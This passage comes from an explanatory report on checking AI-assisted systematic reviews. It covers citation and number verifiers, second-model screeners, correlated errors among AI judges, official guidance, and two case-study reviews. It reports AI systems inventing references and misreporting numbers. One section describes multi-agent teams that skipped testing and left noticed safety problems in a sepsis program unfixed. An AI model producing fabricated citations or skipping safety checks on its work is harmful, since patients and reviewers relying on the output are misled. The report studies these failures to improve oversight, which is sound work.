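A more demanding precaution is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Sánchez recommends this for doctors but calls its benefit an untested hypothesis. The best evidence for reviews is indirect and comes from pairs of people. Two people who extract data independently make fewer errors than a pair in which one extracts and the other checks. A review could copy the independent arrangement by having AI and a person each extract the data, with a person settling the differences. This would lose much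 of the 41 minutes saved, because somebody would still have to read the paper and fill in the table.

A reasonable compromise is for a person to independently extract only the numbers used in the main pooled estimate, and to verify the rest against highlighted passages. In the walking example, that means extracting six values per trial, or 60 in all. The person who extracts them shouldn't see the AI's table until they have finished.

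A team can also test its own checkers with the method Irons and colleagues used. If it plants 20 wrong values in the AI's table, a checker who catches 80% of errors will find about 16, and one who catches 40% will find about 8. Some of the planted errors should be deletions, since models and people make those errors most often. The team must also keep a list of the planted errors so it can correct any that the checker misses.

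## Tests of automated checks and second models

Software can check every citation and number in a review, which people rarely do, but each kind of check detects only certain errors. Testing links won't reveal a misquoted source, and comparing claims with their sources won't reveal a missing trial.

### Does the source exist?

The simplest way to check a reference is to open its link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) examined links from ten commercial systems, all now old. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, depending on the system. The team looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the link as invented if it had no copy there. By that test, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of their links. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these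 pages may once have existed.

Google's deep research system, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Most of OpenAI's failed links were to real pages that had since gone offline.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive. The models could use it to correct their answers to 435 questions:

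| Model | Failed links without the program | Failed links with it | Links it could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The program couldn't classify links when a website blocked it or the connection failed. When the team opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of each model's links would be dead, more than the known failures that remained.

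The model also has to act on the warnings. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. A team could avoid this by having software remove flagged links automatically. Even a capable model can pass the test by replacing a dead link with any working page, and the experiment didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

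References without links need a different check. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program that retrieves the closest publication record and has an LLM score the match from 0 to 10. A middle score suggests a real paper with garbled details, and a low score suggests a fabricated or unrelated work. This distinction would have helped with the *PNAS* commentary, whose references probably began as real papers.

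### Does the source support the claim?

A working link can lead to a relevant page that contradicts the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, a finite sum. The sentence cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum.

Tests of links and relevance can miss a decline in accuracy. In experiments reported in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), deeper searching made cited claims less accurate, while these simpler measures of citation quality stayed the same. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a possible explanation from van Dort and Heuss, who studied the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether its statement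 came from the cited passage.

To check support, a program has to find the claim, obtain the source, locate the relevant passage and judge whether the passage backs the claim. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, tested each step of such a program, which uses GPT-5.6 Terra:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find sentences with citations | Nearly all found |
| Obtain the full text | 57.6% of references (86% in computer science, 35% in biomedicine) |
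| Put the right passage among the top three | 98% of claims checked against abstracts, 68% against full papers |
| Judge support, given the right passage | About 73% correct |
| Judge support, given passages from the program's own search | About 64% correct |

Most of the missing papers were behind paywalls. This matters less for the studies included in a systematic review, because the team already has their full texts.

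On eight complete manuscripts, the program's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the program's verdict was "partly supported" and the annotator's was "supported". This is the safer kind of error, but it can create a lot of work. On one set of biomedical citations, the program's accuracy was 72% if "partly supported" counted as "supported" and 32% if it counted as "not enough information", so at least 40% of its verdicts were "partly supported". That verdict is right when a claim leaves out a qualifier from its source, such as "in people over 65", but a reviewer who gets it for two citations in five will have trouble spotting the serious cases.

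*GANDR* (2026) describes a citation checker for legal answers that sorts claims into four classes. Two law-trained annotators agreed with each other 88.5% of the time (kappa 0.85). On the claims where the annotators agreed, the checker chose the same class only 45.8% of the time (kappa 0.28). It often agreed with them that a claim lacked support but labelled the problem differently. The checker is therefore more useful for deciding which claims a person should read than for giving a final verdict.

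Some tests of checkers don't use human judgments as the standard. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* took its correct answers for relevance and factual support from six LLM judges. A high score could partly reflect mistakes the tested model shares with those judges.

### Does the number belong to that quantity?

A number can appear in the source and still be wrong in the review, like the standard error of 7.1 that a model copied into the column for standard deviations. In *Beyond fabrication*, a study from October, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments, by tracing numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files.

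Of 211 reported results, 53 lacked support. Six of those did not appear in the files. The other 47 did, but they described something else, such as a standard deviation reported as an average or one run's result reported as the average of three. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the team estimated that about four in five unsupported results were of this second kind.

One automated checker compares a paper's reported numbers with its result files in three steps. It first finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each entry. Finally, it repeats the comparison with nearby false values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the reported number only if it matches better than all of them.

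One paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a setting for the experiment, so the program didn't certify the result.

The team compared this program with a simple search for the number and with Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the three best-matching entries for each number:

| Check | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
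|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Number and context match | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

The simple search is almost useless here because it accepts nearly everything. The context checker certifies only 23% of all results, and 92% of those are correct. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are also correct, so the lack of certification is a reason to check a number, not evidence that it is wrong.

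The two better checks work well together. On results the team had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers both checks accepted were correct. A review team could accept the numbers that the software confirms, use an LLM to sort the rest, and have a person read the doubtful ones. But published trials come as articles, without the labelled result files that the software searches, so it might do worse on them.

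### A hundred planted errors

The checks so far look for one kind of mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, asked AI systems to find any fault in a paper. The benchmark, from November, contains 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026. These are some of the results:

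| System | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial reviewing tool) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial reviewing tool) | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | – |

Using several systems helped much more than rerunning one. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times, and the extra runs found nothing new.

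The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that it had reported all measures and exclusions, along with its details of preregistration (a public plan made before the study). Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only their favourable results, but no system mentioned the omission. A checklist of what every paper should contain would be an obvious remedy, though Litvak didn't test one.

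The benchmark didn't measure false alarms. The 11 systems on its leaderboard made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. Until someone sorts the unmatched comments, we can't tell how much a team would have to read to find the 93 errors.

The counts are approximate because an LLM decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. It is also not known how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

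### GPT-5 as a third screener

A second model can also do the same job as the people and draw attention to disagreements. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, had GPT-5 and two people screen the full texts of 251 papers for three orthopaedic topics. A senior author settled every disagreement, which meant reading 14 papers:

| Disagreement | Papers | Senior author agreed with GPT-5 |
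|---|---|---|
| The two people disagreed | 7 | 7 |
| The people agreed with each other but not with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 |

The second row is the better argument for a third screener, because two people working without one would never have discussed those papers again. GPT-5 found one eligible study that both had missed and correctly rejected three that they had included. It was wrong about the other three, including two eligible studies that it rejected. Overall, it kept 37 of the 39 eligible studies. The perfect score in the first row is encouraging, but it covers only seven papers, so the true rate could be as low as 59%.

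Nobody checked the 237 papers on which all three screeners agreed. If all three had wrongly rejected a study, the rejection would have counted as correct. GPT-5 had also chosen the 251 papers from 4,353 abstracts, so the people never saw the studies it rejected at that stage. Reviewers who want a true third opinion should have people screen the abstracts too.

### Two models extracting the same data

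The same research group tested whether two models could replace two people in data extraction. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 48 items from each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young people. An orthopaedic resident compared the results with data that people had extracted and checked:

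| | Gemini 3 Pro fully correct | Gemini 3 Pro incomplete or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 fully correct | 315 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 incomplete or wrong | 11 | 45 |

At least one model was fully correct for 339 of the 384 items (88.3%). The abstract gives 365 items (95.1%), but the paper's detailed counts don't add up to that.

The models mostly failed on the same items. GPT-5.2 gave 56 incomplete or wrong answers and Gemini gave 58. Both failed on 45 items, compared with about eight expected if their failures had been independent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.75, so by the formula for correlated checkers, the two models were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones.

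Strict marking may explain some of this. For instance, an answer counted as incomplete if it gave an average without its range. Any mistake in the human data would also have made both models appear wrong. But comparing two models still can't reveal details that both leave out.

Vivekanantha and colleagues suggest using disagreements between the two models to decide which items a person should verify, though they didn't test this. In their data, the models gave matching answers for 342 items, 27 of which were incomplete. The count of matching answers seems to exclude cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, of which there could be up to 15. A person who checked only the disagreements would therefore review about 30 to 40 items and miss 27 to 42 others that were incomplete or wrong.

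Each model was fully correct about 85% of the time, and 88% to 92% of the time when their answers matched. That is a useful gain for $3.22 in total model fees, but it is too small to justify skipping human checks on the numbers that go into a pooled estimate.

### Why nine judges can count as two

Larger panels have the same problem. In a May 2026 paper, Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

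All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

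Some of these pairs were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may have been a reasonable reading. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because even on the pairs where people largely agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than models do. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the answers treated as correct also came from humans.

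Using stronger models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In tests reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers about 92% of the time, but their three votes together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Although the models came from three different companies, their errors were more alike than those of three Gemini models tested on the same examples.

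Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes but not always better decisions. A panel of six strong and five weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong models alone. A team should choose its panel by testing it on examples with known answers, rather than by counting companies or votes.

This is compatible with Litvak's benchmark, where adding systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, whereas a majority vote discards a problem that only one model notices. If a review team has time to deal with the false alarms, following up every objection is safer than letting the majority overrule it.

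Models can also differ in how strict they are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 reassess the integrity of 30 papers written by AI agents. It passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The two judges worked in different software, so the models may not account for the whole difference. Each was highly consistent when it repeated an assessment, so running one judge several times would not have revealed the disagreement.

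### Who checks when agents work as a team

Adding agents can even reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but no program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

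With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was three points with Mythos Preview on a different task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The risk that a team will do worse is therefore hard to predict from the model alone.

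In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and agents that noticed a problem were less likely to try to fix it. Each agent tended to stick to its own part of the work. Having agents review one another didn't reliably help, even when their instructions were to look for safety problems in the whole program.

Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this with written safety requirements. The written requirements alone helped less and did not make the agents test more.

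These experiments used only Claude models and did not include literature reviews, but a review system that divides the work among agents could fail in a similar way. One agent might search well and another write well, while neither checks that the conclusion is still limited to people over 65. A team could make one agent responsible for comparing the final text with the protocol. If that agent runs on the same model as the others, it may miss the same errors, so a person should still check the main conclusion.

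## Official guidance and reviews that report their own checks

The main official advice on which checks to make and how to report them is a joint statement from November 2025. Flemyng and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (mostly social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

### What the joint statement asks of authors

Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and people must oversee its use. Authors must also explain why each tool is sound and suits their review. They can cite a published evaluation or a well-justified use in a similar review. If they doubt that those results apply to their topic, they may need to pilot the tool on it. Flemyng and colleagues warn that a pilot takes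 time and skill, so authors should first consider whether the tool is worth the effort.

Authors should disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including decisions about eligibility, risk-of-bias ratings, data extraction, synthesis, and drafts of text about the strength of the evidence. They should also disclose AI used for plain-language summaries, which is sensible because models often broaden a finding. They generally don't have to disclose help with spelling or grammar.

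Flemyng and colleagues treat using AI as a trade-off like those teams already make between their resources and the urgency of a question. A team should consider how much risk of a changed conclusion the review's users can tolerate, and what could reduce that risk. A charity might accept AI as the second screener for a quick overview of walking programmes. The guideline panel should be much stricter, because the estimate of 8 minutes is close to the panel's threshold of 10 and one miscopied number could push it over.

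The statement includes a template for the protocol. Authors fill in the tool's name, version, date and developer, the tasks it will do, and any changes to its normal settings. They also explain why its output is good enough for this review, how they or others have tested it, and what its known limitations are. The template has no separate space for the number of outputs someone will check or the error rate at which the team would stop using the tool.

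### The latest advice from RAISE

The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers. According to Thomas and Hair, the RAISE team posted the first version in September 2024 and the second in summer 2025. The team has updated it twice since then and submitted it to a journal. More than 30 people joined the work, which began with a survey with 164 responses.

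Nine of the joint statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so the two documents aren't independent opinions. Both are expert consensus, and nobody has yet tested whether reviews that follow them reach sounder conclusions.

Under RAISE, teams examine a tool's purpose, underlying data, performance, usability, licence and documentation, then decide whether to proceed, proceed with safeguards, or reject the tool. *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng's June 2026 Cochrane article, reports that the current recommendation for every LLM-based tool is to proceed with safeguards. The team must either have people verify the output or test the tool within the review.

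In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz say teams should test a tool within the review if it screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality. If the tool helps to word the question, translate search queries or draft text, they say a person should verify its output.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz also advise teams to ask whether developers kept their test data separate from the data they used to build the tool. Lai and colleagues found that published evaluations rarely make this clear. Many teams will therefore have to test the tool themselves or use it without that assurance.

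"Human oversight" also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reads all of the AI's output. In Flemyng's account, a team meets this requirement by examining the tool, justifying its use and reporting that use fully. These steps make people responsible for the decision to use AI, but they don't establish how well people catch errors when they do read the output.

### The rules at Cochrane and NICE

Cochrane, which publishes its own reviews, has put these expectations into its review template. Under the current disclosure text, authors describe how they reviewed, verified or overrode the AI's output. The 2025 protocol template had no separate entry for this.

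NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, sets a different test from Cochrane, whose authors have to show that AI does no harm to the review. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* restricts AI to cases where it has demonstrable value. It requires a clear rationale from the companies and assessment groups that submit evidence, and they should also discuss their plans with NICE. NICE's *How this position statement was developed* lists possible uses of AI in reviews but states that the list isn't an endorsement.

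According to *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026), the position statement was still NICE's current guidance in February 2026. NICE uses such statements for preliminary guidance on methods that are still developing.

For *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026) searched the websites of 53 comparable agencies. By October 2025, only NICE and its counterparts in Germany and Canada had issued formal guidance on AI in reviews.

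### Who decides what is good enough?

There is no agreed pass mark, so the review team sets its own, even though the team saves time if the tool passes. Flemyng advises teams to choose their thresholds in advance.

CESAR, the Cochrane project that will compare several AI tools with traditional methods, had to choose some. It will stop using a tool that crosses either limit:

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Stop if even the favourable end of the 95% interval is |
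|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | above 3% | above 2% |

The first limit removes tools that are clearly poor, and the second removes those that have little chance of reaching the target.

Some human teams would fail this test. In the field test by Gartlehner and colleagues, people made major errors in 2.7% of data items when working without AI and in 2.5% when checking Claude's work. If the 9,341 items were independent, the favourable ends of the intervals would be about 2.4% and 2.2%, so CESAR would drop both methods, assuming it defines major errors in the same way. A strict standard is reasonable for a new tool, but a team that rejects a tool on this basis may return to a method that also falls short of the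 standard.

The thresholds rest partly on opinion. CESAR's team drew on RAISE, expert advice and a survey of 92 people. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) describes the survey. For AI screening, its summary figures for expected recall ranged from 85% to 92.5%, but some respondents were unsure what recall and precision meant. Respondents supported AI as long as its errors didn't affect the review's findings. That is the right criterion, but none of the four measures in the table tests it directly.

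### A 25% spot check

There is no official number of items to check, so teachers and review teams choose their own. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University that teaches students to verify every reference a general chatbot supplies. For data that a platform such as Elicit extracts directly from papers, Gogovi considers checking a stratified 25% sample sufficient for most research purposes.

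Checking more where errors are more likely makes sense, but Gogovi gives no test or source for the 25% figure, and the course evaluation doesn't provide one either. Students' confidence in detecting AI's false statements rose from 2.88 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, but the evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure whether students caught more errors.

A tool that reads directly from papers can still make many errors. Nested Knowledge, another review platform, averaged 72.9% accuracy in the health-economics test by Wang-Silvanto and colleagues. At that rate, checking a 25% sample would quickly reveal a problem, but the team would still have to check the rest. If only one decisive number is wrong, a random 25% sample will miss it three times out of four. A spot check is better for deciding whether to trust a table than for correcting it, so the numbers that enter the main pooled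 estimate need a full check.

### A review in which AI did nearly everything

Two reviews from autumn 2026 show how teams fill these gaps. The first left an unusually large share of the work to AI. Abogunrin and colleagues found 111 AI-assisted health reviews published by September 2025. None used a fully autonomous tool, and about two-thirds of the uses of AI were in screening titles and abstracts.

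Barbilian, Moga and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, reviewed 639 studies on bone implants shaped to fit individual patients. AI agents running on Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the search code, screened the records, extracted the data, appraised the studies and drafted the text. The human authors directed the work and reviewed the instructions, the corrections and every section of the manuscript.

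The team fixed its protocol on 2 September 2026, before retrieving any records, and dated every later change. Simple text rules then removed 2,682 of the 5,059 records, for instance because they never mentioned an individualised device. The system screened 25 of these excluded records again and found no mistakes. Barbilian and colleagues point out that such a small sample could have missed up to 353 wrong exclusions.

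Two models from different companies screened the remaining 2,377 records without seeing each other's decisions. A record was excluded only if both models rejected it. They both rejected 1,453 records, and the audit of 25 records didn't include any of these, so errors the models shared could have gone unnoticed.

The review also tested its search. Several large databases were unavailable, so the system searched engineering sources for the same concepts and found 610 records that the review lacked. Two of a random sample of 40 were clearly eligible, which suggests that the review had missed about 31 studies (95% interval 8 to 101).

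### Correct in 85% to 100% of records

The team checked the accuracy of the extracted data on a random sample of 60 records. Two AI adjudicators from different companies read each record's text and chose the correct value for each field. Where they agreed, their answer became the reference standard. The original data matched this standard in 85% to 100% of records, depending on the field, with 89.3% for eligibility.

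These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The adjudicators disagreed about at least one field in 15 records, and the score excludes the disputed fields, which were presumably among the hardest. The fields were also descriptive, such as body region or study type. The numbers in the pooled estimates came from a separate extraction that the system ran only once, so the 85% to 100% figures don't apply to them.

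One of those estimates turned out to be wrong. It compared how far custom and conventional implants ended up from the surgeon's plan. The result is a standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Here, negative values favour custom implants:

| Studies pooled | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All seven, as in the submitted version | −0.72 (−1.32 to −0.13) |
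| Five that measured distance from the plan | −0.85 (−1.69 to −0.01) |
| Four in which a smaller value also meant a better result | −1.21 (−1.69 to −0.74) |

One of the original seven studies had compared patients' anatomy before and after surgery without referring to the plan. Another reported deviations with plus and minus signs, so a larger number could mean a better fit. It had counted in favour of conventional implants, although it found custom ones more accurate. As with a standard error copied into the wrong column, the system had misinterpreted a number that was in the paper.

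The submitted version therefore had the right direction but a distorted size. The new figure is still tentative, because the team narrowed the pool of studies after seeing the first result and only four small ones remain. Barbilian and colleagues rate the certainty as very low.

Other checks caught more basic failures. The second set of AI readers detected that the system had attached the wrong articles to most records. The system then discarded the affected work and retrieved every text again. Later, an AI assessor found a web page in place of an article, and a wider search turned up 14 such cases. These machine checks were useful, but they can't show how many errors remain.

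Barbilian and colleagues acknowledge that no person verified even a sample of the screening or the data, and they describe their map of the evidence as "a machine-generated artefact that has been checked by machines". Both screeners also followed the same written instructions, so none of the reported checks could reveal a gap in those instructions.

Readers can see this weakness only because the review discloses its tools, dates and instructions more fully than most. A person could have reduced the weakness by independently judging the same 60 records and a sample of those that both models had rejected.

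### A review in which people checked a sample

Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues gave AI a smaller role in *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (2026). An umbrella review summarises other reviews, in this case 220 meta-analyses. To select them, two people screened each record and a third settled disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4, already an old model when the review appeared, then extracted the data and rated the quality of each meta-analysis.

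| | Implant design | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fixed before the search | No advance registration |
| Screening | Two AI models | Two people |
| Sample used to check extraction | 60 records | 25 of 220 meta-analyses (11%) |
| Who judged the sample | Two AI models | Two people, with a third for disagreements |
| Accuracy | 85% to 100%, by field | 92.8% for data, 96.6% for quality ratings |

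The accuracy figures aren't comparable because the fields and reference standards differ. The second set is easier to trust because people judged the model's answers, although they may have missed errors that an independent extraction would reveal.

Lloyd and colleagues set a pass mark of 90%, which they describe as higher than the accuracy reported for people. The model passed, with 998 of 1,075 data fields correct. If the 195 unchecked meta-analyses have the same error rate and as many fields each as the checked ones, their data contain about 600 errors. Claude wrote its summaries from the articles themselves, so these errors wouldn't automatically carry over into the text, but anyone who reuses the published table could copy them.

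The team expected to keep changing its prompts and models, so it published a log of its decisions instead of registering the review in advance. That is understandable for a new method, but without registration, readers can't confirm that the team chose the 90% mark before seeing the results.

People checked the final text more closely. Topic-modelling software had grouped the meta-analyses into 16 themes based on their abstracts, and Claude summarised the articles in each theme. One person checked the data, conclusions and references in all 16 summaries. Six of 150 statements were wrong, and five of those were effect sizes or confidence intervals. Four members of the team also read every summary to check that it made clinical sense. But the formal check for missing information covered only three themes, in an earlier draft. The reviewers were therefore better able to catch a false statement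 than an important finding that Claude had left out.

Both reviews are case reports in which no second team answered the same question without AI, so neither can show whether AI made its conclusions better or worse. Abogunrin and colleagues rated 51 of the 111 earlier reviews as having a high risk of bias and 51 as having a low one, but without similar ratings for reviews done by people alone, these figures can't show whether AI affected the risk. CESAR should provide a fairer comparison, across about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews.
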